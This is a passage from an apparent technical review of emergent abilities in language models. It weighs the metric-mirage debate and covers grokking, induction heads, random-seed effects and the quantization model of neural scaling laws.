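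Wei and colleagues also tried scores that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. This is only weak evidence that the scoring isn't responsible, because partial-credit scores can be steep too. In simulations, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that ROUGE-L-Sum, a common measure of overlap between texts, changes sharply with small changes in the error rate. A kink in the loss is harder to attribute to the choice of score. The clearest example in Wei's reply to the critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, is a task of transcribing from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the kink is large.

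### When only a complete answer is useful

Wei's main objection was that exact match often measures what people want. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but neither is useful, and any rule for giving them partial credit would be arbitrary.

In the essay *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% within a small range of jump heights. Many real tasks have this form, especially reasoning tasks, because the model has to get a series of steps right and one mistake can make the later steps wrong.

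These points are correct, but they don't contradict the mirage argument. If a job takes 50 correct steps, a model that improves from p = 0.90 to p = 0.99 goes from almost useless to quite useful. Its user will experience this as a sudden gain, even if nothing sudden happened inside the network. So people should care about the jump, as Wei and Barak explain, even if it arises in the way Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo describe.

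The more damaging objection is that we can't always use p to predict when a skill will appear. If we know that a task consists of 50 similar steps, we can measure p on small models, extend its curve, and calculate when a larger model will manage the whole task. This is easy for addition, because each sum has one right answer, which a tester can check digit by digit. But there are many acceptable ways to repair a program or prove a theorem, and Barak notes that we may not know how to break such a task into simpler parts until someone has solved it. So a developer might forecast a new model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute can't.

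Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. Wei agreed that a smooth substitute score would be very valuable if it could forecast the all-or-nothing one, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence of one that could. His own team had seen the loss improve in small models, but that hadn't let them predict where the threshold would be.

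Wei also answered two objections about the charts. The first was that the jumps look steep only because the compute axis is logarithmic. He redrew the GPT-3 arithmetic results on a linear axis, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained. The second was that improvement would look continuous if developers trained enough models of intermediate size. He accepted that this might be true, but replied that a forecaster with only the flat part of the curve would still not foresee the rise.

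### From the probability of the right answer to a multiple-choice mark

The three authors of the mirage paper later looked into why prediction is so hard, together with a larger team. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of openly available models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed each question through the calculation that turns a model's output into a mark:

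1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write next.
2. Convert this back into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the options on offer. This gives the correct option's share.
4. Give a mark of 1 if the correct option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

After each step, they measured how closely each question's result followed training compute across the models of one family. They used correlation, which is 1 when the result always rises with compute and 0 when the two are unrelated. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 after the first step. The second step did not change the correlations when they compared rankings. After the third, only about 40% of the questions were still above 0.75, and the fourth lowered the correlations further.

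The third step causes the problem because it takes the incorrect answer options into account. The invented numbers below show how a model can get better at a question but lose the mark for it.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Probability of wrong option A | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Probability of wrong option B | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Probability of wrong option C | 0.005 | 0.005 |
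| Correct option's share | 50% | 40% |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the correct option twice the probability that the smaller model does, so its loss on that option is lower. But it gives option A five times the probability that the smaller model does, which makes A the most probable option. The correct option's 40% would have been the highest share if the wrong options had split the remaining 60% evenly.

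In the models the team tested, the probabilities of the right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased. This makes some sense, since a model that has learned what sort of phrase belongs in an answer should assign a higher probability to all the options. However, even when two questions had the same probability for the correct option, the probabilities of their wrong options could differ by several orders of magnitude.

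Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues explain why such ups and downs don't cancel out over a large test. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the mark changes only if one of them is probable enough to compete with the correct option. There is no reason for a model to gain as many marks as it loses this way.

They also found that the Brier score doesn't solve the problem, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 paper, which described improvement under the Brier score as smooth and predictable. The score avoids all-or-nothing marking, but it can't restore the information lost in the third step.

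Wei and colleagues had seen signs of the same mechanism in 2022. On three multiple-choice tasks, the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers moved together as LaMDA models got larger, then separated at about the size where accuracy began to rise sharply.

The 2024 study tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and its correlations describe individual questions, which are noisier than a benchmark's average. It still suggests that a forecaster would need a separate curve for every wrong option on every question. The team thought this might be possible but left open whether anyone could extend such curves accurately to larger models.

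### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average score can also stay flat while accuracy rises on some questions and falls on others. If accuracy falls from 60% to 50% on the easy half of a test and rises from 10% to 20% on the hard half, the overall score stays at 35%.

Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found something like this on six multiple-choice tasks with known jumps. They tested 56 models and scored each answer as −(1 − s)², where s is the share of probability the model gave to the correct option. The score is 0 for a model that is certain of the right answer and −1 for one that rules it out. For each task, they identified by eye the amount of compute at which accuracy took off. They then sorted the task's questions by the average score of the models below that threshold and divided them into groups,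 with ten groups for MMLU's 14,042 questions.

As models grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then rose again. Below the threshold, these changes roughly cancelled out, so the average barely moved. The threshold was close to the point where scores on the easy questions began their second rise. After that point, both groups improved together and the average rose sharply.

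Wu and Lo suggest that the results on the hard questions arise because those questions contain a distraction. One asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat doesn't flow from and to. The correct option is "cold to hot without external energy". Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² operations gave it an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four options. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "doesn't". As models improve, they may first get better at answering the question without the negation, which lowers their score, and only later take the negation into account. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest a form of double descent, in which mid-sized models fit the quirks of their training data too closely and larger ones recover. They present both explanations as possibilities and didn't test either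 by changing how the models were trained.

Part of the pattern may also come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo used the same models to identify the easy questions and to plot the curves below the threshold. If these models shared a bias that happened to favour the right answer to a question, it would count as easy, and scores on it would fall once slightly larger models lost the bias. One of the easiest questions asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The options run from 90% down to 30%, and the small models' average probabilities fell in the same order, from 0.44 for the first to 0.09 for the last. This could reflect historical knowledge, or only a bias towards the first option or the largest number.

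Still, the finding is useful for forecasting from models below the threshold. Using only those models, Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard groups and averaged the two. On MMLU, the averaged curve predicted the rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy missed it. But unlike someone forecasting in advance, they already knew where the threshold was and chose the form of their curves after seeing the patterns.

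### Which claims hold up

Wu and Lo's score is continuous, so the same data can be used to test the mirage argument. On a set of questions in Persian, the score improved smoothly where accuracy had jumped, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo would expect. But on MMLU and arithmetic, it still rose sharply past the threshold. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain that sharp rise, though some of it may be because the 56 models differ in training data as well as compute.

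Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that the probability of a single correct token can stay very small for much of a training run and then jump between one saved copy of the network and the next. This is a cleaner example because the score doesn't involve multiplying probabilities across a long answer or choosing from a list of options. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, likewise concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

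The Stanford group was right that a scoring rule can make steady progress look like a jump, and that a model that scores zero may still have learned something. But the group went too far in calling the choice of score "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities.

Wei and colleagues were right that several families of models scored near chance over a wide range of compute and then did much better. In their definition, though, they conclude too quickly that nobody could have predicted a skill that smaller models lack. Whether a small model has a skill depends on how many questions the tester asks and how the tester marks them, as the GPT-3 arithmetic results showed. A tester who also measures other things may be able to predict the skill. Compute may not be the best quantity to extrapolate from, since Du and colleagues found in 2024 that some skills appear once pretraining loss falls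 below a certain level, whatever the size of the model.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking a newly reported jump by replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible, looking at easy and hard questions separately, varying the prompts, and removing the solved examples from them. It also advises looking inside the network for a quantity that starts to change before the score does. A jump that passes all these checks is more likely to reflect a real change in the model.

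### Larger models that do worse

Scores can also fall as models get larger, which researchers call inverse scaling. On Wu and Lo's hard questions, scores follow U-shaped curves, falling at first and then rising.

One entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, negated ordinary multiple-choice questions. Smaller models guessed, but larger ones did worse than guessing because they answered the question as if the "not" were missing. A model can also learn human mistakes. On TruthfulQA, a test built around things that people often get wrong, larger GPT-3 models repeated more falsehoods than smaller ones. Yet on a multiple-choice version, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher model did much better than chance, while smaller Gopher models did not. A decline over one range of model sizes is therefore weak evidence of how larger models will do.

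More recent work still finds cases where larger models do worse, in a minority of tests. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 benchmark problems on which small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. The study selected these problems because they showed the reversal, so the size of the gap isn't very informative. Their share of each benchmark, between 3.9% and 11.3%, is more informative.

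*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, and found 375 cases in which a smaller model beat a larger one on some type of question, often involving visual perception or spatial reasoning across several images. When the researchers had both models reason step by step, the larger one recovered 43.5% of the questions it had lost, but it remained clearly behind in 96 of the cases. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), however, presents tasks on which models become less accurate when they reason for longer.

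The choice of score can even determine whether larger models look better or worse. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to forecast events in a strategy game. For quantities such as a nation's treasury, each model gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers scored these forecasts with a rule that covers the whole range of possible outcomes, then compared the results with each model's Epoch Capabilities Index. More capable models made better forecasts over the shortest period (a correlation of 0.67) but worse ones over the longest (−0.42).

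When the models answered yes-or-no questions about the same game, such as whether a treasury would be larger than before, the more capable ones did better even over the longest period (0.45). The relationship with capability also reversed when Merrill and colleagues converted the percentile forecasts themselves into yes-or-no forecasts, so the different questions weren't the cause.

To find the cause, they showed models the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics, as numbers without explanation, and asked what would come next. In the simulation, public-health measures later brought each epidemic down. More capable models were better at spotting the exponential growth and continued it further, so their high estimates were far above the simulated outcomes and they scored worse (the correlation between capability and score was −0.62). When the growth was linear instead, followed by the same kind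 of drop, more capable models scored better (0.61).

The index measures general capability, which also depends on data and post-training, so these correlations can't isolate the effect of scale. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the two together made them worse than either did alone.

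A yes-or-no score barely penalizes an upper estimate that is wildly high, because a forecast can be on the correct side of the threshold however far off it is. The more capable model may well be the better choice for someone who only wants to know whether cases will pass a given number, but a hospital using the upper estimate to decide how many beds to prepare would be better off with the weaker model.

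## Can a network acquire a skill suddenly during a single training run?

Yes, at least small networks and a few language models can. Researchers have seen a network go from guessing to near-perfect accuracy, or learn a new way of predicting text, within a small part of a training run. Some of these changes are visible in the loss, so an all-or-nothing score can't have created them. None is instantaneous, because each training step changes the parameters only slightly. In the best-understood cases, the parameters had been changing steadily for a long time before the skill appeared.

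### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to divide modulo 97. In this kind of arithmetic, numbers wrap around after 96 the way hours wrap around after 12, so 90 + 10 is 3. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1.

There are 9,312 such problems. The team trained the network on half of them and held back the rest. The network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting the embedding. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn what "49" meant only from the problems that contained it.

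Within 1,000 steps the network got almost every training problem right, but it had only memorised them. It did little better than guessing on the held-back problems until about step 100,000, and it came close to perfect accuracy on them only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this late generalisation grokking.

In this run, the delay before grokking was more striking than its speed, although people often describe grokking as sudden. The well-known chart of it has a logarithmic axis, which gives the last 900,000 steps the same width as the 90,000 before them. On a linear axis, the rise would span much of the chart.

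The delay also depends on how much data the network gets. In another task, which involved combining permutations of five objects, training on 25–30% of the problems was barely enough for the network to generalise. Around that size, a 1% cut in the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on new problems followed accuracy on the training problems more closely. On one formula, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised in the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the problems.

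### What happened during the delay

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took a similar network apart to see how it worked. Theirs had one layer and added numbers modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, all of them in every step, and began to get new pairs right after about 10,000 steps. It had learned to add by rotation:

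1. Turn each input into an angle. The number a becomes a rotation by 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number called the frequency.
2. Combine the two rotations, using the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. This gives the angle for a + b. Numbers above 112 wrap around automatically, because a full turn leads back to the start.
3. For each possible answer c, rotate back by the angle for c and take the cosine. The result is 1, the highest possible value, when c is correct.
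4. Do this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and add up the results.

One frequency would not be enough. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

To test this explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's output, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, the network did slightly better than before.

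They could then measure how far the method had developed in each saved copy of the network. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change more smoothly than the skill, start to change before it, and are causally linked to it. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, so it falls as the rotation method improves. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training problems when the five frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on rotation rather than memory.

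| Phase | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss fell. Test loss stayed high, and the five frequencies played no part. |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Training and test loss stayed flat. Restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose. |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss dropped suddenly, and the parameters shrank sharply. |

The network had therefore learned the rotation method before its answers to new problems improved, but it also kept the memorised solution until the cleanup. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Rotation needs smaller parameters than memorising thousands of separate answers, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards rotation and then removes the memorised answers.

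This is excellent evidence that a sharp rise in test accuracy can follow gradual changes inside a network. It is much less useful for warning people about new skills, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to track. They acknowledge that they couldn't have predicted when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism.

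Weight decay can't be the whole explanation either. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without it or some other form of regularisation, meaning a rule that discourages memorising. But Power and colleagues turned weight decay off for their million-step run, and their network still generalised. Nanda and colleagues also found that the delay disappeared with enough training data. The training and test losses still fell sharply together partway through the run, so a network can learn abruptly without memorising first.

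### Long plateaus without memorisation

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied a task that isolates this kind of abrupt learning. The network receives a row of random bits, for example 50 of them, and has to tell whether the number of 1s among three particular bits is odd or even. It isn't told which three matter, and there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Finding two of them doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to make the count odd or even. In the main experiments, every training step used new random examples, so the network had nothing to memorise.

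Most of the networks showed no visible progress for a long time, and then their error fell rapidly to zero. The loss was also flat during that time, so a continuous score would not have revealed any progress.

The network does not seem to find the right bits by random search. If it did, some runs should succeed early, but none did in a million trials. The timing also depended mainly on the network's random starting parameters rather than on the random examples it saw.

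Barak and colleagues could show what happens instead in a simplified network. It splits the bits into three groups with one relevant bit in each, calculates a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the three sums. On average, training changes only the weights of the relevant bits, and each of these grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three start at 1, each follows

dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t)

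where t is training time, scaled so that the weight would become infinite at t = 1. Suppose that each group has 10,000 bits. The irrelevant bits keep their weight of 1 and together add noise of about ±100 to each sum, which drowns out the relevant bit until its weight is of similar size.

| Time, t | Weight of each relevant bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 50.03% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 50.9% |
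| 0.99 | 100 | 66% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 99.9% |

The weight grows continuously from the start and has increased tenfold by t = 0.90, when accuracy is still 50%. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy comes in the last 3% of the time. Barak and colleagues proved that in this kind of network, the share of training time spent at an error of 49% or more approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

The proof covers only the idealised network. For ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues had to rely on indirect signs of progress, such as how far the parameters had moved from their starting values. Two of the fifteen main network designs they tried had no plateau, so the plateau depends on the network as well as the task. Parity is an extreme case, since a partial solution does not improve accuracy. Barak and colleagues leave open how many real tasks, in language or programming, contain something like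 parity.

### Sudden changes in language models

Language models offer some direct evidence. *Emergent abilities and grokking* reports that the first GPT model's ability to tell positive from negative text jumped partway through training in 2018, though this was measured by a single score, which might have exaggerated the change. The induction head is a better-studied example. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed it through the training of 34 transformers at Anthropic.

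An attention head is a part of a transformer that, for each token, picks out earlier tokens and copies information from them. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", the head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which records at each token which token came before it.

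These heads formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. For the larger models, this window was 1–2% of the run. At Olmo 3's batch size, it would last about 300 steps. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which researchers call in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there.

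The change also produced a small bump in the training loss, where it briefly fell more steeply than before or after. Most new skills would affect the overall loss far too little to be noticed. Some predictions got worse even though the average loss fell. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed each earlier "Mrs".

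Induction heads could form at the same time as in-context learning jumps without causing the jump, so Olsson and colleagues altered the models to test the link. One-layer models, which normally can't form induction heads, didn't show the jump. When the team changed the design so that one layer was enough to form them, in-context learning improved in one-layer models too, and it improved earlier in deeper models. Removing the induction heads from small, trained attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

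For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues had only 15 saved copies from each run and didn't try removing the induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of removing such heads from finished models. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at learning artificial sequences from context, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before, though still better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This confirms that induction heads matter in larger models, but tests on finished models can't show how abruptly the heads formed.

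Researchers have made some progress on predicting when a sudden change will happen. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analysed a simplified transformer and found that the training time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. Developers can't apply this formula directly to an ordinary language model, but it links the timing of a sudden change to something they know before training.

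Grammar is another example. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained copies of BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. One may link a noun to its adjective, and another a verb to its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure.

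In all three ordinary runs, the structure appeared abruptly during a steep drop in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Shortly afterwards, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The jumps remained when the team used continuous scores.

To test whether the structure caused the improvement, the team added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. These are the results after 100,000 steps.

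| Syntactic attention structure | Loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, the model's grammar never improved abruptly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. That is a little too strong, because the suppressed model still scored 67% on a test where guessing would score 50%. The penalty itself may also have hurt performance, since it forced the network to do something other than predict words. The experiment does show that the structure contributes to grammatical ability, and it is better evidence than a correlation between the two.

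Surprisingly, the short suppression lowered the loss slightly, although the advantage faded with longer training. Suppressed models seem to learn a different strategy, which produces its own drop in the loss at around step 6,000. If the team lifted the penalty before this drop, the grammatical structure could still form, and did so sooner than usual. If they waited until much later, it never appeared abruptly. The models turned out worst when the team lifted the penalty in the middle of the drop. So what a network learned earlier, as well as how long it has trained, can affect which skills it acquires and when.

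### The same set-up with a different outcome

In the parity experiments, the random starting parameters affected when a network learned the task. In some other tasks, they affect whether it learns at all. A number called a seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the training data. Most scaling studies train one model at each size, with one seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, even though they differed only in their random seed. The share that succeeded grew with network size, and so with the compute used per step.

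The invented figures below show how this produces both smooth curves and jumps. A successful run scores 90% and a failed one scores 0%.

| Runs that succeed | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% |

The mean is the success rate times 90%, so it rises as steadily as the success rate does. The median, the score of the middle run, stays at zero as long as most runs fail and moves to 90% once most succeed. Zhao and colleagues plotted the most common score, which jumps for the same reason. A developer who trains one model at each size sees a similar jump wherever a successful run happens to follow a failed one, and with a different seed the jump could come at a different size.

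The odds don't always change gradually, though. One-layer networks never managed the longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs first appeared quite abruptly at three layers. The average can jump too. In an experiment on turning English statements into questions, it rose from near 0% to about 80% when one kind of sentence reached 10% of the training data.

Scoring doesn't explain the clusters, because the clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a score based on loss. But the researchers compared finished networks, so we can't tell from their results whether each successful network learned its method suddenly or gradually.

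Training a large language model 200 times would be far too expensive, so the team instead took Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained 80 such copies on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, the 0.5-billion-parameter copies split into a group that scored near zero and another that scored at or above 25%, the level of guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter copies scored about 25% or higher. The split mostly reflected whether a model had relearned to answer in the required format, so it is weak evidence about how a model first acquires knowledge or reasoning.

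Complete pretraining runs look more stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) found largely consistent results across ten seeds at each of five model sizes, with some exceptions. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that overall training loss formed a single cluster. Random seed variation is therefore a proven cause of jumps in small networks but only a possible cause in large models.

### Can changes inside the network give early warning?

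If a network reorganises itself before it can perform a task, developers might be able to predict the skill before it appears. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) looked for a signal that wouldn't require working out how each skill works. Billa trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as sorting, addition and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and model. Because the levels of a task are related, Billa counts these combinations as about 48 independent observations.

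The signal is the effective number of dimensions in the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. A hidden state may contain 128 numbers, but if they vary in only two independent ways across examples, it has about two effective dimensions. In every model, the effective number of dimensions collapsed within the first 1,000 steps and later recovered. For modular arithmetic, it fell to about two at every model size, which fits the rotation method, since a rotation takes place in two dimensions.

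Billa counted a skill as acquired once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three saved copies of the network in a row. On the three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), the collapse always came before the network acquired the skill. On easy tasks, the networks often learned during the collapse, so it could not be used to predict the skill in those cases.

The perfect record is weak evidence, because an event in the first 1,000 steps will come before any skill that takes several thousand steps to learn. A useful warning would also have to be absent when no skill follows, but Billa's test on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, suggests that the collapse happens either way. On logical deduction puzzles, the 2.8-billion-parameter model showed the collapse at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000, and its accuracy rose from 0% at step 10,000 to 24% at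 step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. The 410-million-parameter model showed almost the same collapse and recovery on the same puzzles, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%.

The depth of the collapse also didn't predict the order in which networks learned the hard tasks. Billa shows that reorganisation and skill tend to come in a certain order, but a developer who saw the collapse couldn't tell from it when a hard skill would arrive or, based on the Pythia evidence, whether it would arrive at all.

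### Do the results carry over to large language models?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a text on AI agents, suggests, based on grokking, that a developer who has run out of new text might keep training on the old text until the model moves from memorising to understanding.

There are good reasons to doubt that these results apply to language models. Nanda's network went through its training set about 10,000 times before it generalised, whereas most language models train on most of their text about once. Power's training set also contained half of all the possible problems in a small, closed domain with one exact rule. No collection of text covers half of what people could write, and much of language follows no such rule.

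Grokking also seems to depend on the training set-up as much as on the task. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in the artificial tasks where it was best known. One can do this by changing the size of the starting parameters. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) even found it in linear regression, a simple statistical method. Grokking is therefore not limited to toy arithmetic, but producing it in a language task doesn't show that it happens in ordinary pretraining.

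Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking, a switch from memorising to generalising, in ten copies of OLMoE saved during pretraining. OLMoE is an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its loss on different groups of training texts settled at different times, and scores on related test questions improved later, with longer delays for mathematics and code than for common-sense questions. They call this local grokking, and found no moment at which the whole model made the switch.

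The name suggests a stronger result than the evidence supports. The study counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stable, but in a single pass through the data, the loss can be low and stable before the model has trained on that text. The study also grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, so each group's score was bound to rise at about that point. And with ten saved copies of the model from a long run, a sudden rise looks the same as one that took a tenth of the training. The study does support the more modest finding that test scores can keep improving after the loss on related text has levelled off.

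The small experiments thus show that steady changes in the parameters can produce an abrupt gain in skill, but they are a weaker guide to how often this happens. Language models undergo at least one abrupt change, the formation of induction heads. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that there are many more. They grouped examples by how the loss on them changed during training, for both artificial arithmetic and English text, and found frequent breakthroughs on particular groups that were invisible in the overall loss curve.

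## How can many sudden steps add up to a smooth curve?

Averaging many breakthroughs like the ones Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra found can produce a smooth loss curve if they happen at different times. But averaging alone doesn't explain why the loss follows a power law, which also requires the things a network can learn to become rarer in a particular way. Researchers have developed this idea in detail, and several studies from 2026 tested parts of it in language models. The evidence is fairly good that language models learn some things in steps, but much weaker that they learn everything that way.

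### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks learn in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A unit might be a fact, a rule of grammar or a procedure for adding numbers. They make three assumptions:

1. A network either has a unit or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which units it has.
2. Some units lower the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
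3. The unit of rank k helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If α is 0.4, for example, text calls on the tenth unit about 1/25 as often as on the first.

Suppose also that each prediction needs only one unit, and that every unit saves the same amount of loss each time it helps. A network with the first n units still lacks all the rest. Its loss above the floor is therefore proportional to the sum of their frequencies:

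(n+1)^−(α+1) + (n+2)^−(α+1) + … ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(α+1) dk = n^−α / α

This is a power law in the number of units.

If each unit takes up the same number of parameters, the number of units a network can learn is proportional to its parameter count N, and the remaining loss falls as N^−α.

For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a unit only if the training set contains some minimum number of examples of it. Among D examples, the number for the unit of rank n is proportional to D × n^−(α+1). The rarest unit that reaches the minimum therefore has a rank proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the remaining loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters because each further unit is rarer than the last. With α = 0.4, doubling the number of units learned takes twice the parameters but 2.6 times the data.

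To test whether real networks behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with units of known frequency by combining 500 versions of the parity task that Barak and colleagues had studied. Each input contained 100 random bits and a label for the version, and in each version the answer depended on a different set of three bits. They set α to 0.4, so the most common version made up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

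The average loss fell roughly along a power law as the team added neurons, data or training steps. But on any single version, the loss stayed flat and then dropped, and the networks learned the versions roughly in order of frequency. The exponents didn't all match the theory. The networks learned rare versions sooner than the theory predicted, so the exponent for training steps was about 0.45 instead of 0.29.

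*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) solves the equations for a simpler learning system and derives both the S-shaped learning of each skill and the power laws. With one fitted constant, the solution matched a two-layer network trained on the same kind of parity data. So the mechanism works, at least for data that researchers have themselves divided into separate tasks.

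### A task that needs five units

The theory also explains how a skill can appear late and suddenly while the loss falls steadily. For example, a task might need all five of the units ranked 10, 50, 200, 800 and 5,000, while an exam has five questions that each need just one of them. The table uses α = 0.083, the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured for a family of language models.

| Units the network has | Reducible loss left | Exam with one unit per question | Task that needs all five |
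|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 20% | Fails |
| 50 | 69% | 40% | Fails |
| 200 | 61% | 60% | Fails |
| 800 | 55% | 80% | Fails |
| 4,999 | 47% | 80% | Fails |
| 5,000 | 47% | 100% | Succeeds |

The network learns the parts of the task one at a time over a 500-fold range in size, but it can't do the task until it has learned the last one. Going from 800 units to 5,000 takes 6.25 times the parameters and about 7.3 times the data, or roughly 45 times the training compute. For almost all of that increase, the loss keeps falling but performance on the task doesn't improve. The loss curve doesn't show when the network succeeds either, because unit 5,000 removes only about eight millionths of the reducible loss.

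If the last unit had rank 900 instead of 5,000, a network with 800 units would need to grow by only an eighth to succeed at the task. The loss curve would be the same. To predict when the task becomes possible, a forecaster would need to know which units the task requires and how common they are.

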